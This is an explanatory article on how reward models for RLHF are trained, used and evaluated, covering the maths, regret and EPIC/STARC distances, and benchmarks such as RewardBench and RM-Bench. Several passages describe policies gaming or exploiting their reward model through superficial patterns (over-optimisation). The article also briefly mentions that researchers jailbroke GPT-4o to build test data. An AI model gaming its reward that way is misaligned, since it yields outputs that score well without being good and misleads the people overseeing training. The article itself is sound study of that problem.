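# How reward models for RLHF are evaluated, and why the results are hard to compare

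## What is a reward model, and what is it used for?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use this score instead of having a person grade every answer. The best-known use of reward models is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their comparisons, and a language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score only approximates human judgement, and the language model learns from its errors too, so developers want to know how good a reward model is before they train on it.

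In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of gameplay. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI said it had used the method to train ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) traces this history in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and attributes the method's appeal to its usefulness for problems that are hard to specify. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though few could write a rule for what makes an answer helpful.

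### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a language model that already follows instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. Developers sample two or more responses to each prompt and ask people which is better. Each judgement gives a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Some annotators also grade how much better the chosen response is, though Lambert notes that most developers discard these grades. Meta used the grades to train the reward model for Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3, after seeing smaller gains at scale.

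The reward model is usually a language model too. In place of the layer that predicts the next word, it has a small layer that reads the network's internal state at the end of the response and returns a single number. Nobody has told the network what that number should be for any response, since the data hold only comparisons. Training therefore needs an assumption that connects scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$,

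$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the two scores are 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$, so the reward model predicts that people would prefer the first response about 73% of the time. If the scores were equal, the prediction would be 50%.

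To fit the scores, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the annotator chose the response with score 2.0, the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator chose the other, it is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past. Developers commonly go through the data only once, because reward models overfit easily.

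Only differences enter the formula, so the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 12.0 and 11.0, but the difference is still 1.0 and the probability is still 0.73. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities, because it changes the differences. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since the two responses in a pair always share a prompt. The training loss therefore provides no basis for comparing a response that scores 12 on one prompt with a response that scores 3 on another. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero over a dataset, but this is a convention and adds no information about individual prompts.

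### Training the policy

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, trains to write responses that score highly. Left to do only that, it can drift into text unlike anything the annotators saw, where a higher score no longer means a better answer (over-optimisation). The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

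Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses the policy writes. If the starting model gave each of two possible responses a 50% probability and the policy now gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

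This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the two responses with scores 2.0 and 1.0 again, and let the starting model give them equal probability. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy writes the first response 73% of the time, with $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.99% of the time. The same reward model can thus produce a timid policy or an extreme one. Adding a constant to both scores still makes no difference, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a general result: two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

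Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. Practitioners therefore approximate the solution or use the reward model's scores in some other way.

### Three ways to use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. No parameters change. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the developer keeps the first, and would also keep it if the scores were 7, 3, 5 and 2, because only which response scores highest matters. Rejection sampling is similar, but it also fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses.

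Lambert describes two ways of picking the highest-scoring responses. One takes the best response to each prompt, and the other pools the responses to all prompts and takes the highest scores overall. The lack of a fixed zero can affect which responses pooling selects. In Lambert's table of five prompts with four responses each, pooling and keeping five responses would take two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best response scores only 0.6. But the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the level of the fifth prompt's scores. Adding 0.3 to all four scores would leave every preference the same, and the prompt's best response would then tie for the highest score in the table.

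Policy-gradient training is reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser makes responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The difference between the actual and expected reward is called the advantage, and algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method in early RLHF, trains an extra network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each point in the response. PPO also limits each update by no longer pushing the probability of a piece of text in the intended direction once it has changed that way by a set proportion.

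Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, does without the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

For the four scores above, the mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the advantages are roughly 1.43, −0.65, 0.39 and −1.17. Training raises the probability of the top response most, but it also makes the third response more likely, so the scores of the lower-ranked responses matter too. A reward model that always finds the best of four responses but ranks the other three in the wrong order would work perfectly for best-of-N and still give GRPO a poor signal.

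The third use is to label preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues proposed. They turned the formula for the optimal policy round so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, just as any added constant does. What remains is a loss that trains the policy on preference pairs directly:

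$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

In its original form, DPO needs no separate reward model, and the trained policy can itself serve as one, with $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as its score. But DPO trains on labeled pairs of responses, and a reward model can label them. A developer can sample fresh responses from the policy, score them, and label the higher-scoring one chosen and the lower-scoring one rejected. Plain DPO then uses only which response scored higher, so a pair with scores 2.0 and 1.0 counts the same as a pair with 2.0 and 1.9. Some developers skip the scoring. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen responses came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the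 same family.

### Scalar and generative reward models

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which take in text and produce a number from a trained output layer. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgment as text. It reads the prompt and one or more responses, often writes a critique, and ends with a verdict or a rating. An ordinary chat model can do this with suitable instructions (researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge"), and developers also train models specifically for the job. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the usual training checks only the verdict and not the critique, so a model can get full reward for a correct verdict that follows from bad reasons.

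Many generative reward models compare two responses without scoring each one separately, but algorithms like GRPO need a number for each response. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes one solution. The reward model compares each new response with a fixed reference answer. The reward is how strongly it prefers the new response, minus a penalty for excessive length. The reward therefore depends on the choice of reference answer as well as on the reward model.

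Which kind of reward model is better for training depends on which weakness is the greater concern. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, trained outcome models give steady signals with little compute, but a policy can more easily raise their scores through superficial patterns. Generative models resist this better, but their judgements are noisier. Zhipu AI combined both with rule-based checks.

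### Learned rewards in 2026

A reward can come from a program instead of a learned model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the program compares a final answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. This kind of training grew quickly from 2025 with the rise of reasoning models. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes a machine can check, while preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque. Even in mathematics, some outcomes are hard for a program to check because correct proofs and answers can take many forms, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes. StepFun used learned verifiers for science and mathematics questions, and in its tests these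 beat a standard rule-based checker by 2.0% on average.

Rubrics fall in between. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often specific to one prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric requires exactly five distinct artefacts as a hard rule and lists engaging language as a softer principle. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and the results combine into one reward. Although a rubric makes the standard explicit, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes a drawback, that the reward depends heavily on the quality of the model doing the checking.

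*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shows the change most clearly. DeepSeek kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and for the rest it replaced scalar reward models with a generative one trained with rubric-guided data. The same network serves as policy and judge, and reinforcement learning improves both together. There is no separate, frozen reward model to run through a fixed test, so a result for the judge applies only to the point in training when it was measured. It is hard to say how typical this is. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but adds that developers often document the practice only in part, and the makers of the leading closed models publish even less. On the available evidence, developers now rely less on learned reward models and more on programs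 where answers can be checked, and use different forms of reward model for other tasks.

### Two correlation coefficients

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for measures of a reward model that need less and check how well these predict the result of training. They usually do this by computing one of two correlation coefficients over a set of reward models. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. When the set is small, one unusual reward model can change the coefficient a lot. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient computed on the ranks of the values. It equals 1 whenever both quantities put the reward models in the same order, however uneven the gaps between them.

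## What does it mean for a reward model to be good?

Researchers judge reward models by at least five standards, and a reward model can do well by one and badly by another. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that one kind of evaluation is often not enough, because the link between a reward model and the final policy is unclear.

| Standard | A good reward model... | Who relies on it |
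|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human choices | scores the response people chose above the one they rejected | makers of most preference benchmarks |
| Agreement with verifiable correctness | scores right answers above wrong ones | makers of benchmarks for maths, code and reasoning |
| Closeness to a true reward function | matches the function that defines the task, apart from harmless differences | theorists, and researchers working in simulated environments |
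| Quality of the resulting policy | leads to a policy that gives good answers | developers choosing a reward model for training |
| Trustworthy probabilities | implies a 73% preference where 73% of people have it | anyone who uses the size of a score difference and not just its sign |

### Human preference and correctness

Human choices are the natural standard, since a reward model learns from them. The usual test counts how often the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score in preference pairs it did not see in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) combines this test with a test of correctness in one benchmark. The preference test uses 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. The correctness test uses questions whose answers a program can mark. The paper connects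 the two tests by assuming that human experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

Ordinary voters don't always choose the correct response. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied votes cast on the same website between April and July 2025. They selected maths questions with a definite answer, had two language models mark the responses, and kept the 2,143 comparisons on which the markers agreed. In 23% of these, only one response was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. In another 67%, both responses were correct, but voters picked a winner in 56% of those. Some of the disagreement between voters and markers may come from the markers' mistakes, but the researchers also saw voters choose wrongly on calculations with taxes, discounts and square roots.

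A reward model that reproduced all of these votes would therefore miss the correct answer in about a quarter of the comparisons where only one response had it, and one that always found the correct answer would disagree with the votes just as often. Which model is better depends on what the developer wants. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, puts following instructions first, then factual and logical correctness, then style. It relies less on human judgement for correctness, arguing that people judge style and instruction following fairly easily but find correctness harder to judge as problems become more complex.

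Correctness is not enough to choose between two poems, though. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 human preferences between pieces of creative writing that were matched for factual accuracy and length. Scalar reward models agreed with the human choice 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Generative reward models that reasoned before judging reached 81.8%. The paper concludes that current RLHF methods mainly learn to detect objective errors. A reward model that has learned mainly this could be almost useless for fiction even if it does very well on maths.

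People also disagree with each other, so a claim about "human preference" has to specify whose preferences it covers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on general criteria such as helpfulness when preferences often depend on the user. Some votes reflect hardly any preference, so a reward model shouldn't learn much from them. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The responses often differed very little, but users picked a winner 79% of the time.

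### Judging by the policy

Frick and colleagues write that the "ultimate test" of a reward model is whether it leads to good performance after RLHF. The argument is that developers want the policy, and the reward model is a means to it. *R-Align* (2026) supports this view with a comparison of two generative reward models that had similar benchmark accuracy. The policy trained on one kept improving, while the policy trained on the other collapsed, although the reward rose steadily in both runs.

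Besides being expensive, the test can give the wrong result, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A good reward model fails if the training algorithm works badly, and a bad one can pass. Suppose an agent can reach three places and the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the reward model passes. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the place the user likes least. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) accordingly recommends that evaluators examine the reward mechanism as well as the policy.

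Someone or something must also judge the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against relying only on the reward model used in training, because the policy has learned to exploit that model. Independent human comparisons or factual checks avoid the problem. Experiments often use a gold reward, a score that the researchers treat as the truth.

### Policy regret

With a gold reward, researchers can put a number on how much a policy loses by training on an imperfect reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, adapted the idea of regret from general reinforcement learning to RLHF. Let $J_{r^*}(\pi)$ be the average gold reward of policy $\pi$'s responses, and let $\lambda$ be the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the starting policy. Then

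$$\mathrm{Reg}_{r^*}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi'} J_{r^*}(\pi')-J_{r^*}(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J_{r^*}(\pi')-\min_{\pi'} J_{r^*}(\pi')},$$

where the maximum and minimum run over policies $\pi'$ whose KL divergence from the starting policy is below $\lambda$. If the best policy within that distance earns an average gold reward of 9, the worst earns 1, and the trained policy earns 7, the regret is $(9-7)/(9-1)=0.25$. Zero means that the policy has done as well as it could.

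The limit on KL divergence makes the comparison fair. A policy that has barely moved from its starting point will get a lower gold reward than the best possible policy, even if its reward model is perfect. Comparing it only with policies that have moved no further separates the reward model's errors from the effect of keeping the policy close to its starting point. Dividing by the denominator removes the gold reward's scale, so multiplying all gold scores by ten does not change the result.

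Nobody can search all policies within a given distance, so Wen and colleagues compute a substitute, the normalised drop ratio. They optimise the same starting policy twice with the same settings, once for the reward model under test (giving $\pi$) and once for the gold reward (giving $\pi^*$), and compare the gains:

$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{J_{r^*}(\pi)-J_{r^*}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{J_{r^*}(\pi^*)-J_{r^*}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

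Higher is better, despite the name. A value of 1 means the reward model produced all of the gain available from the gold reward, 0 means it produced none, and a negative value means the policy got worse.

The substitute differs slightly from the original quantity. In best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence depends only on N, so the two policies are equally far from the initial policy. Wen and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their PPO runs, so the two policies can end up at different distances from it. Their gold reward is also another reward model, since no one has access to a function that returns true human preferences.

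### Ten responses and two reward models

Two reward models can have the same accuracy but different regret. For example, ten responses to one prompt, with true scores from 10 (best) to 1 (worst), form 45 pairs. One reward model ranks the worst response first and the others in the correct order, so it gets the nine pairs that include the worst response wrong. Another also gets nine pairs wrong, but only among the five worst responses. Both are right on 36 of 45 pairs, an accuracy of 80%.

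| Reward model | Its ranking, shown by true score | Accuracy | Average true score with best-of-2 | True score with best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 100% | 7.33 | 10 |
| Worst response first | 1, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 80% | 6.33 | 1 |
| Errors among the lower five | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 80% | 6.91 | 10 |

With all ten responses to choose from, the reward model that ranks the worst response first picks it, while the other model picks the best response. A random choice would score 5.5 on average, so the normalised drop ratios are −1 and 1, as far apart as they can be in this example.

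With best-of-2, where the policy draws two of the ten responses at random, both reward models beat a random choice, with ratios of 0.45 and 0.77. The reward model that ranks the worst response first is therefore mildly useful under weak selection and disastrous under strong selection, because a larger sample is more likely to include the response it badly overrates. Its accuracy is 80% in both cases, so whether it is good depends on how strongly the policy will be optimized against it.

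### Distance from a true reward function

If the true reward function is available, researchers can compare a reward model with it directly, without training a policy. But the size of the difference between the two sets of rewards is not a reliable measure of whether they rank policies the same way, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates an enormous difference but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign differ very little but rank policies in opposite orders.

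A useful distance must therefore ignore changes that leave the best policy the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is one such change. Another is potential shaping, which applies to agents that move through a series of states. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$ and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. In a maze this could mean a bonus for each step towards the exit and a corresponding penalty for each step back. Over a long path the intermediate terms cancel, and what remains depends only on where the agent started. No route gains an advantage over another.

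When a language model's whole response counts as one action, the episode ends after that action, so shaping only adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues found the same freedom in the Bradley–Terry model, where adding a prompt-dependent constant to the reward doesn't change the predicted preferences.

Gleave and colleagues built a distance that ignores both changes, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first converts each reward function to a standard form,

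$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $a$ is the action taken and the expectation averages over randomly drawn states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$. If someone has added a potential to $R$, these averages contain the same potential with the opposite sign, and it cancels. EPIC then computes Pearson's correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

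$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Because correlation ignores scale, so does the distance. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

For one prompt, this amounts to correlating two lists of scores. Suppose each reward model in the ten-response example gives its top response 10 points, the next 9, and so on. The one that puts the worst response on top has a correlation of 0.45 with the true scores and a distance of 0.52. The one with errors among the lower five has a correlation of 0.77 and a distance of 0.34. The distance therefore distinguishes two reward models with the same accuracy, but it doesn't predict the result of best-of-10 either. A reward model that puts the best response last and is otherwise right also has a distance of 0.52, yet it picks the second-best response rather than the worst.

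The distance limits how bad things can get. Let $\pi_A^*$ be the best policy for reward $R_A$ and $\pi_B^*$ the best for $R_B$, and let $G_{R_A}$ be a policy's total expected reward under $R_A$. Gleave and colleagues proved that

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*)-G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*)\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The left side is the unnormalised regret from optimising the wrong reward. On the right, $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the rewards and $K$ measures how well the chosen transitions cover what the two policies do. If a policy often does something that is rare in the comparison data, $K$ must be large and the guarantee is weak. If the data don't include that behaviour at all, no $K$ is large enough and there is no guarantee.

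Gleave and colleagues designed a reward for a simulated maze, called Mirage, that matched the true reward except near a false goal, where it gave more reward. On data from random movement, Mirage had a distance of only 0.017 from the true reward, while a reward model learned from preferences had a distance of 0.069. Yet the policy trained on the learned reward model got a return of −5.57, close to the −5.19 from training on the true reward, while the policy trained on Mirage got −30.4. Mirage's distance rose, to 0.397, only when the data mixed random and expert movement. Any fixed set of test responses can likewise miss errors on responses it doesn't include, whatever metric is computed from it.

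Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same. Their own distances, the STARC metrics (short for Standardised Reward Comparison), also have a standard form, a rescaling and a final comparison. But the standard form also ignores any shifting of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leaves the action's average reward unchanged. Two rewards then have distance zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. If $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, the loss under the true reward $R_1$ from moving to $\pi_2$ satisfies

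$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. This limits the loss as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, much like the regret in RLHF. There is a matching lower bound as well: if the distance is large, some move that looks like an improvement under $R_2$ loses a lot under $R_1$. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can give a lower bound for every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference. The STARC metrics avoid this difficulty because each one applies to a particular environment.

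Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, and a comparable STARC metric's was 0.856. Estimating the distance by sampling is harder in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 when the true value was 0, although the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly.

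Both distances ignore the scale of the scores, but scale affects RLHF when the KL penalty strength $\beta$ is fixed. Doubling every score then has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from the reference model. Two reward models at distance zero can therefore produce different policies unless the developer adjusts $\beta$. Doubling the scores doesn't change which policy is best within a given KL divergence.

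The larger obstacle is that nobody can write down the true reward behind people's preferences between essays, whereas researchers write the reward for a simulated maze themselves. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large human dataset. If the stand-in is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, a reward model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus $\epsilon$. For human preferences, though, $\epsilon$ is unknown. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used human labels instead, which works when people only need to say whether a simulated robot has reached its goal. Without a reference, researchers can still see which reward models resemble each other. Gleave and colleagues think large clusters are more likely to be right, but *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022)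 points out that EPIC cannot show whether any of the models is correct in this case. Reward models trained on the same data may share a mistake.

Even if the true reward were known, a reward model's closeness to it would not fully determine how good the model is. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some errors speed up training, for instance by giving too low a score to a mediocre response that the policy would otherwise get stuck on.

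### Trustworthy probabilities

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 1.0 implies a 73% probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. A reward model is well calibrated if people do prefer that response in about 73% of such cases. Multiplying all the reward model's scores by ten turns the same difference into 10, which implies a probability above 99.99%. Its accuracy, best-of-N choices and EPIC distance stay the same, so none of them would show that the probabilities are now far too extreme.

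This matters when the strength of a preference feeds into training, as it does in StepFun's comparisons with a reference answer. Probabilities can also be wrong for particular kinds of response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered responses to add features such as jargon or vagueness, then compared how often reward models and people preferred the altered versions. The two rates differed for every feature it reports on, and the smallest gap, about 15%, was for added structure.

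Calibration seems much less informative for choosing which reward model to optimise. Wen and colleagues found that a common measure of calibration error had a rank correlation with their regret measure of only 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. The result for best-of-N is unsurprising, because best-of-N ignores the size of score differences.

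## How is preference accuracy measured?

Preference accuracy is the share of labelled comparisons in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. For a test set $D$, where each prompt $x$ comes with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$,

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in D}\mathbb{I}\big[r(x,y_c)>r(x,y_r)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Random scores would get about 50%. Both responses answer the same prompt, so it does no harm here that Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. The size of the difference doesn't matter either: 4.48 against 4.47 counts as much as 9 against 1. An exact tie counts as a mistake. Ties are rare for scalar reward models but common for judges that give whole-number ratings.

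The same test works for a model trained with DPO if the tester has the reference model that its score depends on. When *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) left out the reference model, the accuracy of one DPO model fell from 58.8% to 44.6%, which is worse than guessing.

The formula doesn't specify what goes into $D$. Benchmarks differ mainly in how their makers choose the prompts, obtain the responses and decide which response is better.

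### Strong answers against weak ones

Early developers tested reward models on held-out parts of the datasets they had trained on. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, replaced this with a common test of 2,985 comparisons in four sections:

- Chat (358 comparisons) mostly sets a strong model's answer against a weak one's, for example GPT-4 Turbo's against that of Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model.
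- Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) rewards refusing dangerous requests, and also answering harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code against code with bugs, and reference solutions in maths against a language model's incorrect ones.

The overall score is not the plain share of correct comparisons. In the Reasoning section, 447 maths comparisons count as much as 984 code comparisons. A fifth section, made from older human preference data, has half the weight of each of the others. The best open model in the 2024 paper scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four main sections and 74.3 on the older data, so its overall score was

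$$\frac{96.9+76.8+92.2+97.3+0.5\times 74.3}{4.5}\approx 89.0.$$

RewardBench is now mainly of historical interest because good reward models all score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. By early 2025, the best had reached 97% on its reasoning data, according to *JudgeBench*, which suggests that some of the test data may have been used in training. Many of the comparisons were also easy from the start. If the better answer comes from a much stronger model, a reward model can often identify it by its length or polish without detecting any error in the other answer.

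### Errors that are hard to see

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to remove this shortcut. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most of the test. In one example, the correct response says that the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one is identical except that it says "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct response 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47, but it gave 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect response.

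For chat prompts, the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers. Human annotators then checked that the original was correct and the altered version was not. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept one response that passed an automatic check and one that failed. GPT-4o rarely writes harmful answers, so an uncensored model wrote those for the safety pairs.

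Each response has three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt, at three levels of difficulty.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
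| **Chosen: formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

A comparison is hard when the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The best reward model in the 2024 results averaged 70.1%, with 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard maths comparisons it scored 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Models with nearly the same average score can have opposite faults. BTRM-Qwen2-7B averaged 64.9% and SOLAR-10.7B averaged 64.8%, but the first scored 90.7% on easy comparisons and 34.5% on hard ones, while the second scored 57.5% and 69.4%. The first prefers elaborate answers and the second leans towards plain ones.

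The size of the test is slightly uncertain because Liu and colleagues give the number of chat prompts as 129 in one place and 183 in another. The smaller number brings the total to 1,327 prompts, which agrees with the figure of about 1,330 that *AdaJudge* (2026) reports.

*JudgeBench* also uses responses from a single model, but on harder questions. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept only questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. An automatic check failed some answers only because of their format, which would have given judges an easy clue. The researchers therefore had a second language model mark every answer and removed those on which it disagreed with the check. The benchmark contains 350 pairs: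 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

Using one model to write all the pairs keeps the style constant but makes the test unusually hard for that model. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 64.3% accurate on pairs written by GPT-4o and 44.8% accurate on a second set it wrote itself. Other models were also less accurate on Claude's pairs, so some of the drop is because those pairs are harder in general.

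### Ordinary prompts, with labels from GPT-4 or from voters

Most conversations have no reference answer to check a response against, so *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) relies on ratings from GPT-4. Its prompts, about 3,200 in 49 scenarios, come mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Fourteen language models wrote the responses. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good response should have, then rated each response on a five-point scale. Two responses form a pair if their ratings differ, but by less than 2.5 points, because a wider gap would make the choice too easy. This produced over 18,000 pairs.

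RMB also has lists in which one winner faces several losers. The reward model gets credit for a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser:

$$\text{List accuracy}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i}\mathbb{I}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{\mathrm{win}})>r(x_i,y_{ij}^{\mathrm{lose}})\big].$$

Here $M$ is the number of lists and $P_i$ is the number of losers in list $i$. The product is zero if the winner loses any comparison. Each winner has at least two losers, so random scores would put the winner first in at most a third of the lists, and in fewer when the lists are longer.

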